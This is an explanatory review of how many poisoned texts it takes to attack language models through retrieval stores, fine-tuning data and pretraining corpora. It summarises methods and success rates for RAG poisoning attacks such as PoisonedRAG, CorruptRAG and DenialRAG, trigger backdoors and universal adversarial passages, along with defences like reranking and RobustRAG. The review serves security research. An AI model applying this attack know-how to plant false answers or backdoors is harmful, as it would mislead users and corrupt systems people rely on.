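# How much poisoned data an attack needs: retrieval stores, fine-tuning sets and pretraining corpora compared

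## What a poison budget is and where poisoned data can enter

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants texts, images or records in a collection that a machine-learning system will later learn from or search. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when the target was a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Spammers later sent millions of emails to try to skew Gmail's spam classifier.

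The poison budget of an attack is the number of planted items it needs to reach a stated success rate. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give attackers three places to plant these items. An item may be a document in the pretraining corpus, which holds more web text than anyone can check by hand. It may be an example in the smaller set that a company uses to fine-tune the model. It may also be a passage in the store of documents that many finished products search before they answer.

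Suppose someone wants a chatbot to answer that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) mentions this harmless, easily checked falsehood as the kind of error an attacker might plant. What happens to the planted text depends on where it ends up.

### One false answer in three places

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant texts from a retrieval store, such as a copy of Wikipedia or a company's internal files, and gives them to the model along with the question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. An encoder turns each text in the store into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system converts the question in the same way, scores each stored text by how close its embedding is to the question's,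 and keeps the k best. The model reads only these top-k texts from the store, usually a handful out of what may be millions.

A planted passage about the two rivers must therefore rank among the top k for the question and then lead the model to answer "the Yangtze". Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A passage that ranks too low has no effect. A million extra articles about football would hardly matter either, because they would not outrank the planted passage on a question about rivers.

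The model receives the passage as input each time someone asks a question close enough to retrieve it. The passage doesn't change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so deleting it should also remove the wrong answer.

Text that enters through training changes the model's parameters. Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, adjusts the parameters to better predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens of mostly web text. Everything after that is post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, so that the model learns to do as users ask. Post-training also includes preference training and reinforcement learning, which push the model toward responses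 that people or automatic graders score highly.

In a fine-tuning set, the river falsehood would be a few examples in which a user asks about the two rivers and the response names the wrong one. Training makes only a few passes through the set, and the model processes each example once per pass. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for a single pass, in batches of 32. With 100,000 clean examples, that is over 3,000 parameter updates, and each planted example contributes directly to only one. The example has its effect during training, before anyone uses the model. The hard part is getting it into the set, because developers curate these collections. They often buy data from outside contractors, though, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Souly and colleagues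 concede that researchers know less about how practical this would be.

Pretraining data are easier to reach, since anyone can publish a web page with a false claim about rivers. The page's inclusion probability is the chance that a crawler collects it and the developer's filters let it through. If included, the page lands at an arbitrary point in an enormous corpus. The model usually trains on it once, then on a great deal of clean text, and then goes through post-training. For the attack to work, the model must retain the false claim through all of this later training.

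Zhang and colleagues wrote dialogues on 50 factual comparisons, always favouring the wrong answer, and on 50 product comparisons. They made these dialogues 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus and pretrained models with roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on it. After post-training, the models still leaned toward the planted answers on questions held back from training, even though the prompts contained no trigger phrase.

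NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage and classifies tampering with fetched documents separately, as attacker control of outside resources. The distinction matters for defence, but in every case the attacker's practical question is how many texts to plant.

### Counts, rates and success

Researchers often report a poison rate instead of a budget, meaning planted material as a fraction of the whole. One converts into the other given the length of the items:

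poison rate = (number of planted items × average length in tokens) / total tokens

Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poison rate was 0.00016%. Their 600-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of its data. The attack worked on both models, even though the poison rates differed more than twentyfold. The 0.1% rate in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues would mean a billion planted tokens in a trillion-token corpus, or roughly 600,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

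Some papers compute the rate over items, ignoring length. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of poisoned training examples divided by the total number of training examples. This matches the rate over tokens only when poisoned items are about as long as the rest. In one experiment in *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction-tuned models, 20 poisoned examples make up 2% of the training set. If those examples were twice as long as the others, they would contain nearly 4% of its tokens.

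A document count also leaves out length, which an attacker can increase. Anthropic, which ran the 250-document experiments with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. For a retrieval store, the natural poisoning rate is planted passages divided by all passages, but it is of little use because the model reads only the top k retrieved passages.

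A budget also needs to be reported with a success rate. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted, though studies define success differently. Zou and colleagues count the target questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer, such as "the Yangtze" for the river question. Zhang and colleagues use a looser test for planted beliefs. They count a success when the model assigns a higher probability to a response with the false answer than to one with the true answer, whether or not the model actually generates the false one.

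Both pretraining studies use perplexity to measure attacks meant to produce gibberish. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability a model gives the average token in a text. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a perplexity of 100, above which the average token has a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues look for a rise of more than 50 over the perplexity of the model's ordinary output.

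The poison budget can depend on the attack success rate (ASR) the attacker needs. In one configuration of *PoisonForge*, planting 20 examples instead of 10 raised the ASR from 4.8% to 28.6%. Twenty examples might be enough there for an attacker who needs only occasional success, but not for one who needs the behaviour every time.

### What the attacker is trying to do

Budgets also depend on the attacker's goal, and the budget for one goal is a poor estimate of the budget for another. NIST divides poisoning into targeted, backdoor and availability attacks, categories that fit language models reasonably well.

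A targeted attack, such as the river falsehood, changes the answer to one or a few chosen questions. Everyone who asks gets the wrong answer, and the rest of the model's behaviour stays much the same. In a retrieval store, the budget for this goal applies per question. Zou and colleagues usually got their false answer by planting five texts for each question, so an attacker who wanted false answers to a hundred unrelated questions would plant about 500.

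A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. A backdoored model asked for the world's longest river would normally answer the Nile, and would answer the Yangtze if the prompt contained the trigger. The trigger is often a short string, but Fendley and colleagues also describe attacks in which it is a writing style, a sentence structure or a subject. Backdoors appeal to attackers because they are hard to notice. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, the models did so on up to 100% of prompts that contained it. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable in perplexity from that of clean models, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Unlike a planted false belief, though, a backdoor has no effect until someone gets the trigger into the input.

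An availability attack makes the model worse at everything, rivers included. Here the fraction is the usual measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corpora with a controlled share of corrupted tokens and measured how much perplexity on clean text rose compared with a matched clean model. Writing Δ for that relative increase and ε for the poison rate, they found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

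Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a are fitted constants. They also prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-behaved optimum, the exponent a should generically equal 2, so that halving the poison would quarter the damage. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers and drifted with model size and training time. They attribute this to heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the signal, though they offer the step from their solvable model to real pretraining as a hypothesis. They chose larger poison fractions than backdoor studies use, because general degradation was what they wanted to measure. An attack on this scale is also easier to notice: NIST observes that monitoring standard performance metrics usually reveals availability poisoning.

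The poison budget for the gibberish backdoor is a backdoor budget, because the model works normally until the trigger appears. Its name in the literature, "denial-of-service" attack, makes it easy to mistake for an attack that degrades the model generally.

Comparisons between routes are also misleading when the attacks have different goals. Five passages in a retrieval store produce one wrong answer to one question. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining data create a behaviour that anyone who knows the trigger can cause on any prompt, as long as later training leaves it intact. The ratio of 250 to five therefore does not mean that poisoning a corpus is fifty times harder than poisoning a store.

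For years, researchers measured poison budgets as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, called this percentage "the standard budget measure" but showed that it was a poor basis for comparison. In their tests on image classifiers with 1% of the data poisoned, attack success followed no consistent trend as the dataset grew. Souly and colleagues shifted language-model research to counts, arguing that a fixed percentage of a very large corpus is more text than any attacker could realistically plant. Papers still use the term differently. *PoisonForge* uses "poison budget" for a number of examples, while *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026), a study of tampered add-on modules for compressed models, uses "poisoning budget" for ratios between 1% and 50%.

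The number of planted examples does not by itself determine an attack's effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer one named person in German. Its 500 planted examples lost some of their effect as clean examples were added and the expected number of planted examples per training batch fell below one. So for each route, we need to know how many planted items a given goal takes and how much that number changes as the surrounding data grows. Both affect where an attacker with limited time would plant text.

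## How few passages change an answer in a retrieval store

Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, a small number for stores that hold millions of texts, and from 2025 other groups succeeded with one. So few are enough because a planted passage only has to be retrieved for the question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

### Ranking, then persuading

The retrieval condition, a place in the top k, is usually the easier one to meet. The poisoned passage competes mainly with the few genuine texts that best match the question. An attacker who knows the question can write the passage to match its phrasing, which the people who wrote the genuine texts weren't trying to do.

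For the generation condition, Zou and colleagues assumed that a passage that makes the model give the false answer when read alone will also tend to do so among other texts. This is harder in real use, because the passage may appear beside genuine texts that contradict it, and the model also has what it learned in training.

The two conditions can pull against each other. A text that merely repeated the question would rank at the top and tell the model nothing, while a text written only to persuade might rank too low for the model ever to read it. For a single planted passage, they combine roughly by multiplication:

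ASR ≈ r × g

Here r is the share of questions for which the passage reaches the top k, and g is the share of those for which the model gives the false answer. If r is close to 1, the attacker can gain only by raising g. The formula does not hold for several planted passages, because g then depends on how many of them the model reads.

### Five passages per question

In Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack, each planted passage has one part that helps it rank highly in retrieval and another meant to persuade the model of a wrong answer. They tested it on three public question-answering benchmarks. Natural Questions has a store of 2,681,468 texts and HotpotQA one of 5,233,329, both from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO has 8,841,823 texts from the web. From each benchmark they picked 100 questions with short factual answers and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They then planted five passages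 per question, each built around a claim of about 30 words. For a single question, that is about two texts per million in the Natural Questions store.

The attacker could not see the store or query the model and, in the main setting, had no access to the retriever. The system fetched the top five texts with Contriever, a freely available retriever, and gave them to PaLM 2, a Google model. PaLM 2 returned the false answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Before the attack, the system had answered 70%, 80% and 83% of them correctly. With seven other models, including GPT-4 and versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, the success rate was between 88% and 98%. The success rate also stayed high in a store of 21 million Wikipedia texts.

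The researchers counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, which is slightly generous. One reply counted even though it placed the false answer in an imaginary world and then gave the true one. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions replies by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% on GPT-4 and rose by one percentage point on PaLM 2.

The clearest evidence that an attack must meet both conditions comes from the weaker attacks run for comparison, again with five planted texts per question. Each cell in the table below gives the figures for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, in that order.

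| What the planted texts contained | Share of the top five they took | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The question repeated, with no claim | 100% / 100% / 100% | 3% / 6% / 2% |
| Strings optimised to rank highly, with no claim | 99% / 100% / 97% | 1% / 1% / 3% |
| Strings optimised only to sway the model | 0% / 0% / 0% | 2% / 1% / 2% |
| The false claim, with nothing added to help it rank | 48% / 99% / 36% | 69% / 100% / 57% |
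| Both parts (PoisonedRAG) | 96% / 100% / 89% | 97% / 99% / 91% |

Texts that filled the list of retrieved texts but made no false claim succeeded 1% to 6% of the time. The systems in those tests may still have answered badly, because five empty texts leave a model nothing to work from and the success rate measures only how often it gives the attacker's answer. The strings optimised to sway the model never reached the list.

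The false claim on its own did much better than either. On HotpotQA it needed no help being retrieved, because a text that answers a question tends to resemble the question. On MS MARCO it filled only 36% of the five retrieved places, fewer than two on average, yet it still changed 57% of the answers. This suggests that an attacker can succeed with fewer than five poisoned passages.

More complex systems lowered the attack's success rate but didn't stop it. Zou and colleagues tested two designs that assess retrieved texts before relying on them, and the five passages still succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions. Against an agent that could search several times before answering, the passages succeeded on 52% to 72%.

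### Why five, and why critics objected

Five is also the number of texts the system read. If all five planted passages outrank the genuine ones, the model reads only text that supports the attacker's answer, and only its own memory can contradict it. PoisonedRAG came close to this, as the shares in the table's last row show. Planting more than five passages hardly helped, since the system read only five. Planting fewer lowered the success rate, because genuine texts filled the remaining places.

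Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five texts that the model read were planted. With one planted text, the model gave the false answer on 44% to 54% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The rate rose to 64% to 76% with two, 78% to 84% with three, 88% to 93% with four, and 99% or 100% with five. These figures assume that the planted texts are retrieved, so an attacker who plants a single passage would succeed a little less often if it sometimes failed to reach the top five.

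Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, called the several-passage budget "often unrealistic". (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who poisoned pretraining data.) They ran an unpoisoned system on 50 Natural Questions queries and had GPT-4o-mini judge how many of the five retrieved texts were relevant. Only a few queries had four relevant texts, and most had fewer than three. Five planted passages therefore replace the whole list, which is far more than an attacker needs to outnumber the relevant texts. Placing five texts also takes more work than placing one, and a cluster of texts making the same odd claim is easier to notice.

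The objection is right about cost and detection but goes too far on effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues write that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. In the figures above, however, a single planted text among four others swayed the model about half the time, and success rose fairly steadily with each addition instead of jumping at three, where planted texts become the majority. Their own rerun of PoisonedRAG with one passage per question succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. The extra four passages make the attack more reliable, but an attacker who accepts success about half the time needs only one.

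### One passage per question

An attacker with only one passage can't crowd out the genuine texts, so the attacker has to get the model to believe it over them. Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG to do this. Its single passage presents the correct answer as out of date, which exploits language models' tendency to trust recent information. They tested it on the same three benchmarks, with 100 questions from each, top-five retrieval and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. The models gave the false answer 84% to 98% of the time.

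Almost all of that gain came from a higher g in the formula above. PoisonedRAG's single passage already reached the top five for 97% to 100% of the questions, about as often as CorruptRAG's did, so r was close to 1 for both attacks.

Three papers from 2026 test other ways to raise g. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tests a passage that names the correct answer and rejects it. Removing the rejection and leaving a plain assertion of the false answer lowered average success across four models by 17 percentage points. The paper's main test is the most useful of the group because it compares five single-passage attacks on the same questions across eight models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. DenialRAG's success rate ranged from 94% on Mistral-7B, a small open model, to 31% on GPT-5.5.

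Zhurekbay and colleagues found no attack that was best against every model. A passage containing a bare instruction to give the false answer succeeded on 91% to 99% of questions with GPT-5.2 but only 34% to 43% with DeepSeek-V4-flash. CorruptRAG was the strongest attack on GPT-5.5, at 69% to 91%. Newer models were not reliably safer, since the best attack on GPT-4o, which is much older than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, succeeded on only 41% to 67%. An attacker who has one passage and doesn't know which model will read it may therefore pick a weak design. Adding a second or third passage of a different kind would be a natural way to reduce that risk, though the paper doesn't test such mixtures.

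Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, planted a passage that tells a story of changing knowledge and credits the new answer to several invented authorities. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions across four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, a planted PoisonedRAG passage ranked first for 90% of questions, but the models gave the false answer to only 30% to 46%. ToxicRAG's passages ranked first for 47% of questions and changed 86% to 91% of answers. Once a passage is in the top five, its content seems to matter more than its exact rank, although Lu and colleagues present this as an association, not an explanation.

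These figures are weak evidence about ranking in a large store, however, because Lu and colleagues indexed only the genuine passages tied to their sampled questions. There were between 115 and 127 of these for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO. Lu and colleagues warn against treating the results as if they came from the full collections. They also ran each attack once and can't guarantee that every attack was tested on the same questions.

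Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, tested their attack on the full stores. Their passage states that the correct answer was right in the past but has been officially revised. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it succeeded on 82% of questions from Natural Questions, 82% from HotpotQA and 40% from MS MARCO, where CorruptRAG reached 60%. Across four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the passage's success rate ranged from 24% to 82%.

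This attack also requires queries, which a count of passages leaves out. Before writing the passage, the attacker asks the live system six questions to learn which sources it relies on. Zhao and colleagues tested whether these questions help. Without them, success on Natural Questions was 73% instead of 82%, a gap that could be chance (p = 0.078), and on MS MARCO the questions made no difference. The attack would probably still need only one passage without them.

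All four papers also ran PoisonedRAG with its budget cut to one passage, which gives a common reference point.

| Study | Models that answered | The study's own attack | PoisonedRAG with one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CorruptRAG | Four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | 84–98% | 52–83% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, DenialRAG | Eight models, Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | 31–94% | 25–73% |
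| Lu and colleagues, ToxicRAG | Four open models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% | 22–46% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Logic Hijacking | Four open models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | 24–82% | 10–47% |

The results in the last column range from 10% to 83%, even though the basic design and the three benchmarks are the same. Differences in models and scoring explain some of this variation. Zhang and colleagues follow the PoisonedRAG setup, while Zhao and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reply really endorsed the false answer.

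Results differ a lot between teams, even on the same model. One version of CorruptRAG has a language model rewrite the poisoned passage. Its designers reported that it succeeded on 85% to 89% of questions with GPT-4o, but Zhurekbay and colleagues found a success rate of 36% to 57%. They kept only questions that the unpoisoned system answered correctly, which should make an attack harder. This filter probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because Zhao and colleagues applied it to their own results and lost only two to four points. The false answers, prompts and model versions may also have differed.

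For an attacker planning to use one passage, the reruns are a safer guide than the headline figures, though they still show a chance of success of around 50% or higher against many systems.

### What the tests take for granted

These experiments all use the same three benchmarks, and nearly all the questions have one short answer, such as a name, date or count. Zou and colleagues also tried a fact-checking task, in which the system decides whether texts support a claim, and reached 97%. Nobody in this group tested requests for advice or open-ended explanation, where there is no single string to look for. Zhao and colleagues list this among their limits.

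The samples are also small. With 100 questions and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is almost ten points either way, so many of the differences between rival designs are too small to mean much. The original PoisonedRAG figures come from 2023 models. DenialRAG has the best tests of newer models, and its results don't suggest that the problem fades as models improve.

The researchers also placed the passages in the store themselves, so their counts leave out the work of getting a page written, indexed and kept online.

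The number of passages an attack needs depends most on the assumption that the attacker knows the question. PoisonedRAG assumes the attacker knows its exact wording, which real users will rarely reproduce. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question in five ways without changing the planted passages. Success on the reworded questions fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Attacks that plant a single passage can lose more. When Zhurekbay and colleagues reworded the questions, DenialRAG's success with GPT-5-mini fell from 79% to 64% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 48% on MS MARCO.

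An attacker doesn't need the exact wording of a question but does need to know what people will ask. A passage written for one question has almost no effect on others. When Zou and colleagues asked a poisoned system 1,000 questions that the attack had not targeted, it retrieved planted passages for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. This makes the attack harder to notice, but the number of passages needed grows with the number of questions targeted. Changing the answers to all 3,452 test questions in Natural Questions would take about 3,500 passages at one each, or over 17,000 at five each.

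### Passages meant to surface for any question

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to avoid the per-question budget by optimising strings of characters that a retriever would return for questions the attacker had never seen. A handful of such passages could in principle reach most of a system's users. But the strings are meaningless, so they do poorly on the generation condition. When Zou and colleagues ran this method against their own targets, it produced the attacker's answer on only 1% to 3% of questions (second row of the baseline table above).

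Universal passages also depend on the retriever much more than per-question ones do. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested universal passages on newer retrievers built on large language models and on older, smaller encoders such as Contriever. They gave the attacker full access to each retriever's parameters, the most favourable case for an attack. In each test they optimised either 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens, each against a group of similar training questions. They then planted the passages in stores of millions of texts and measured how often at least one appeared in the top 20 for new questions.

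| Retriever | Natural Questions, 10 passages | Natural Questions, 50 passages | MS MARCO, 10 passages | MS MARCO, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (older encoder) | 78.8% | 94.8% | 49.0% | 89.3% |
| BGE-M3 (encoder) | 6.3% | 21.2% | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| DIVER (LLM-based, for reasoning tasks) | 10.6% | 20.7% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Linq (LLM-based) | 4.5% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 (LLM-based) | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
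| GTE (LLM-based) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Against Contriever, ten poisoned passages surfaced for most new questions on Natural Questions, and 50 surfaced for nearly all of them. Against Qwen3, 50 passages reached about one question in twenty. If coverage kept growing at that pace, an attacker would need around 500 to reach half. Against GTE, 50 passages reached no questions. DIVER resisted the attack less well than the other LLM-based retrievers in the table, so using an LLM doesn't by itself make a retriever resistant.

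The success measure here is also looser than in the per-question studies. A passage in the top 20 has no effect on a system that reads only five texts unless it also ranks in the top five, and Li and colleagues measured only retrieval, not whether any answer changed. When they planted passages optimised for one retriever in a store searched by another, the attack mostly failed, so an attacker who doesn't know which retriever a product uses can expect little from this method.

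Most of the per-question results above also used Contriever, but the evidence so far suggests they would not collapse on newer retrievers. Zhao and colleagues repeated their single-passage attack with BGE-M3 and with BM25, which matches words instead of embeddings, and it still succeeded on an average of 66% of questions across all three retrievers. A passage written for one question ranks highly because it is about that question, and a better retriever will, if anything, rank it higher. An attacker who wants to change many answers on a modern retriever therefore has to target the questions one at a time.

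## What raises or lowers the number of passages needed

The figure of one to five passages per question comes from simple test systems that retrieved the five texts nearest to the question and gave them straight to a model. Real stores differ in size and in how well they cover a subject, and many products split, re-rank or screen texts before the model reads them. Some of these differences greatly change the number of passages needed, but the size of the store matters little.

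### Store size

Suppose a company's store grows from 100,000 texts to 21 million. Almost none of the new texts are about rivers, and those that aren't can push a planted passage about the Yangtze out of the top k only if some of them score very highly by chance.

An illustration shows how slowly that chance builds up. Assume that the scores of irrelevant texts are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N such scores then lies about

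√(2 ln N)

standard deviations above the mean, which gives 4.8 for 100,000 texts and 5.8 for 21 million. (The formula runs about 0.4 too high at both sizes, so the gap between them stays at roughly one.) A store 210 times larger therefore raises the bar by about one standard deviation. A passage that scores 8 standard deviations above the mean, because it is about the question, beats every irrelevant text in either store. A passage that scores 5 would top the small store and probably not the large one.

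Real scores are neither independent nor exactly normal, and a growing store also gains a few texts on the subject, so the argument needs checking against measurements. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, planted one text for each of 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and varied how much of Wikipedia the store also held. The attacker could inspect the retriever (Contriever) and tuned each text to rank highly while reading like ordinary prose. Llama-2-7B answered the questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply endorsed the attacker's false answer.

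| Texts in the store | Planted texts as a share of the store | Planted text in the top ten | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The planted share of the store fell more than 200-fold, while retrieval fell by 12.2 percentage points and the ASR by 18.3. If the attack required a fixed share of the store, the attacker would have needed about 210 texts per question, but a single one still changed two answers in five. The last three rows come from 1,500 sampled questions, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

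The ASR fell faster than retrieval did. Dividing the ASR column by the retrieval column gives a rough estimate of the share of retrieved passages that persuaded the model, which fell from 69% in the smallest store to 56% in the largest. Qian suggests that genuine texts in the larger stores dilute the planted text's influence. Ranking may also explain part of the drop, because the model read only the top five texts while the retrieval column counts the top ten.

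Lu and colleagues ran a smaller version of this test with ToxicRAG. They kept the genuine texts for 100 HotpotQA questions and added random background texts until the store held 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000. ToxicRAG's success varied less across these sizes than the template version of CorruptRAG's did. Each result comes from a single run, so the comparison between the two attacks is weak evidence, but nothing in the results suggests that an attacker needs more passages as the store grows.

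### Genuine texts on the same question

The texts that compete with a planted passage are the accurate ones on the same question. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added more of these to standard question-answering stores, using texts that closely match the target questions and give the correct answer. Their team overlaps with the one that designed CorruptRAG. The table shows the ASR before and after the smaller of their two expansions.

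| Attack | Natural Questions, original | Natural Questions, expanded | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG, template version | 89% | 14% | 100% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a language model | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |

The attack on Qian's store lost 18 points when the store gained almost 21 million mostly unrelated passages. Here the store gained only texts that answer the questions, and PoisonedRAG lost 51 points on one benchmark and 61 on the other. The gap is large, although the results are only loosely comparable because the attacks and models differ.

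The extra texts took places in the retrieved list, which cut PoisonedRAG's retrieval score on Natural Questions from 0.96 to 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the system fetched all the planted texts and nothing else. They also gave the model the correct answer, which raised the share of correct replies under PoisonedRAG from 27% to 65%. The rewritten CorruptRAG passages remained the most effective, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the care put into each text. When many genuine texts answer a question, an attacker can therefore put effort into one strong passage as well as into more passages. Either approach takes little effort when few genuine texts answer the question.

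Coverage also determines whether it helps to let the model read more texts. Increasing k, the number of texts retrieved, makes it easier for a planted passage to be retrieved but harder for it to dominate what the model reads. In the original Natural Questions store, most attacks stayed effective at every k. In the expanded stores, a larger k brought in more planted texts without raising the attack success rate, because more correct texts came in with them. Lu and colleagues varied k from 5 to 100 and found that the effect differed between attacks, though they caution that the system may have cut off part of the context at large k. A product that retrieves 20 texts instead of five therefore gains protection only where its store has 20 good texts to retrieve.

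### How much of the question the attacker knows

The tests so far assumed an attacker who knows the question. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied that knowledge by planting documents that contained all, some or none of the question's words. They used two small public collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents on nutrition). They measured how often a planted document reached the top ten results but did not test any answers.

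With the whole question, one planted document was enough to reach the top ten for every question on SciFact, under a retriever that combines word matching with a measure of meaning. On NFCorpus, one document reached the top ten for 88.9% of questions, and planting five raised that only to 91.0%. The extra documents did push genuine evidence out of the top ten. On SciFact, 66% of questions had a relevant genuine document in the top ten before the attack, 65% with one planted document and 55% with five.

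Partial knowledge went surprisingly far. Sung and colleagues picked out the 162 SciFact questions with at least eight meaningful words and gave the attacker a few of those words at random, with five planted documents per question:

- Two words, about 20% of the question, put a planted document in the top ten for 39.5% of questions.
- Four words, about 40% of the question, did so for 89.5%.

On NFCorpus, two words did far better, but its questions average fewer than three meaningful words, so two often amount to the whole question.

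The small stores probably make the two-word result look stronger than it would be in a large store. A document that shares only two words with the question can be retrieved from a small store but outranked in a large one, like the passage in the illustration that scores 5 standard deviations above the mean. The result for documents containing the full question should carry over better. An attacker may therefore gain more from a few of the right words than from extra passages.

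### Chunking and reranking

Many products add two steps that most of these tests leave out. Chunking splits each document into pieces and indexes them separately. Reranking then uses a second model to reorder the retrieved pieces, reading each one together with the question. This is slower than comparing embeddings but better at telling which pieces are relevant.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three earlier attacks with and without these steps, on the usual three benchmarks and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Their own attack, CRCP, optimises the poisoned text for the whole sequence of steps.

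| Attack | ASR with retrieval only | ASR with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Nie and colleagues attribute the collapse to chunking, which can leave each piece of a planted document less similar to the question than the whole was. They measured how much of the document's similarity remained in its best chunk. With 128-character chunks, the median for the three earlier attacks was about 0.3, and a chunk needed about 0.7 to get through reranking reliably. With 512-character chunks, the median was close to 0.7.

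That last figure suggests that the table overstates how much chunking protects. A document that fits inside one chunk keeps all of its similarity, so a median near 0.7 means most of the planted documents were longer than 512 characters. The original PoisonedRAG passages are perhaps 250 characters long, so a system using 512-character chunks would index them whole. Chunking hurts attackers who write long documents, but they can avoid this by writing short ones.

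Reranking alone weakened the attack much less in Qian's tests. Adding a small reranker cut retrieval of the single planted text from 84.6% to 73.2% and the ASR from 57.5% to 46.8%. Combining embedding search with BM25 cut the ASR to 52.3%, and using both the reranker and the combined search cut it to 41.5%. Larger rerankers did better, leaving the planted text in the top ten for about 68% of questions. None of these drops comes close to the fall to 12% that Nie and colleagues report. Reranking probably weakens a single-passage attack moderately, or severely if the passage is long or optimised only for embeddings.

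### Schemes that guarantee an answer

A defence can also stop a few planted passages from outweighing the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and then combines the answers in a way that limits how much any one group can contribute.

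If the six passages retrieved for the river question are split into three groups of two, one planted passage can spoil only the group that contains it. The three answers might then be "Yangtze", "Nile" and "Nile", and "Nile" wins the vote. To win, the attacker needs planted passages in two different groups, so the scheme raises the minimum number of planted passages from one to two.

Votes are harder to count when answers are free text rather than single names, since "the Nile" and "it is the Nile, in Africa" are the same answer. RobustRAG handles this in two ways. One extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per group and has the model write a final reply from only the common ones. The other combines the groups' probabilities for each next token, which limits a corrupted group's influence because no probability can exceed 1.

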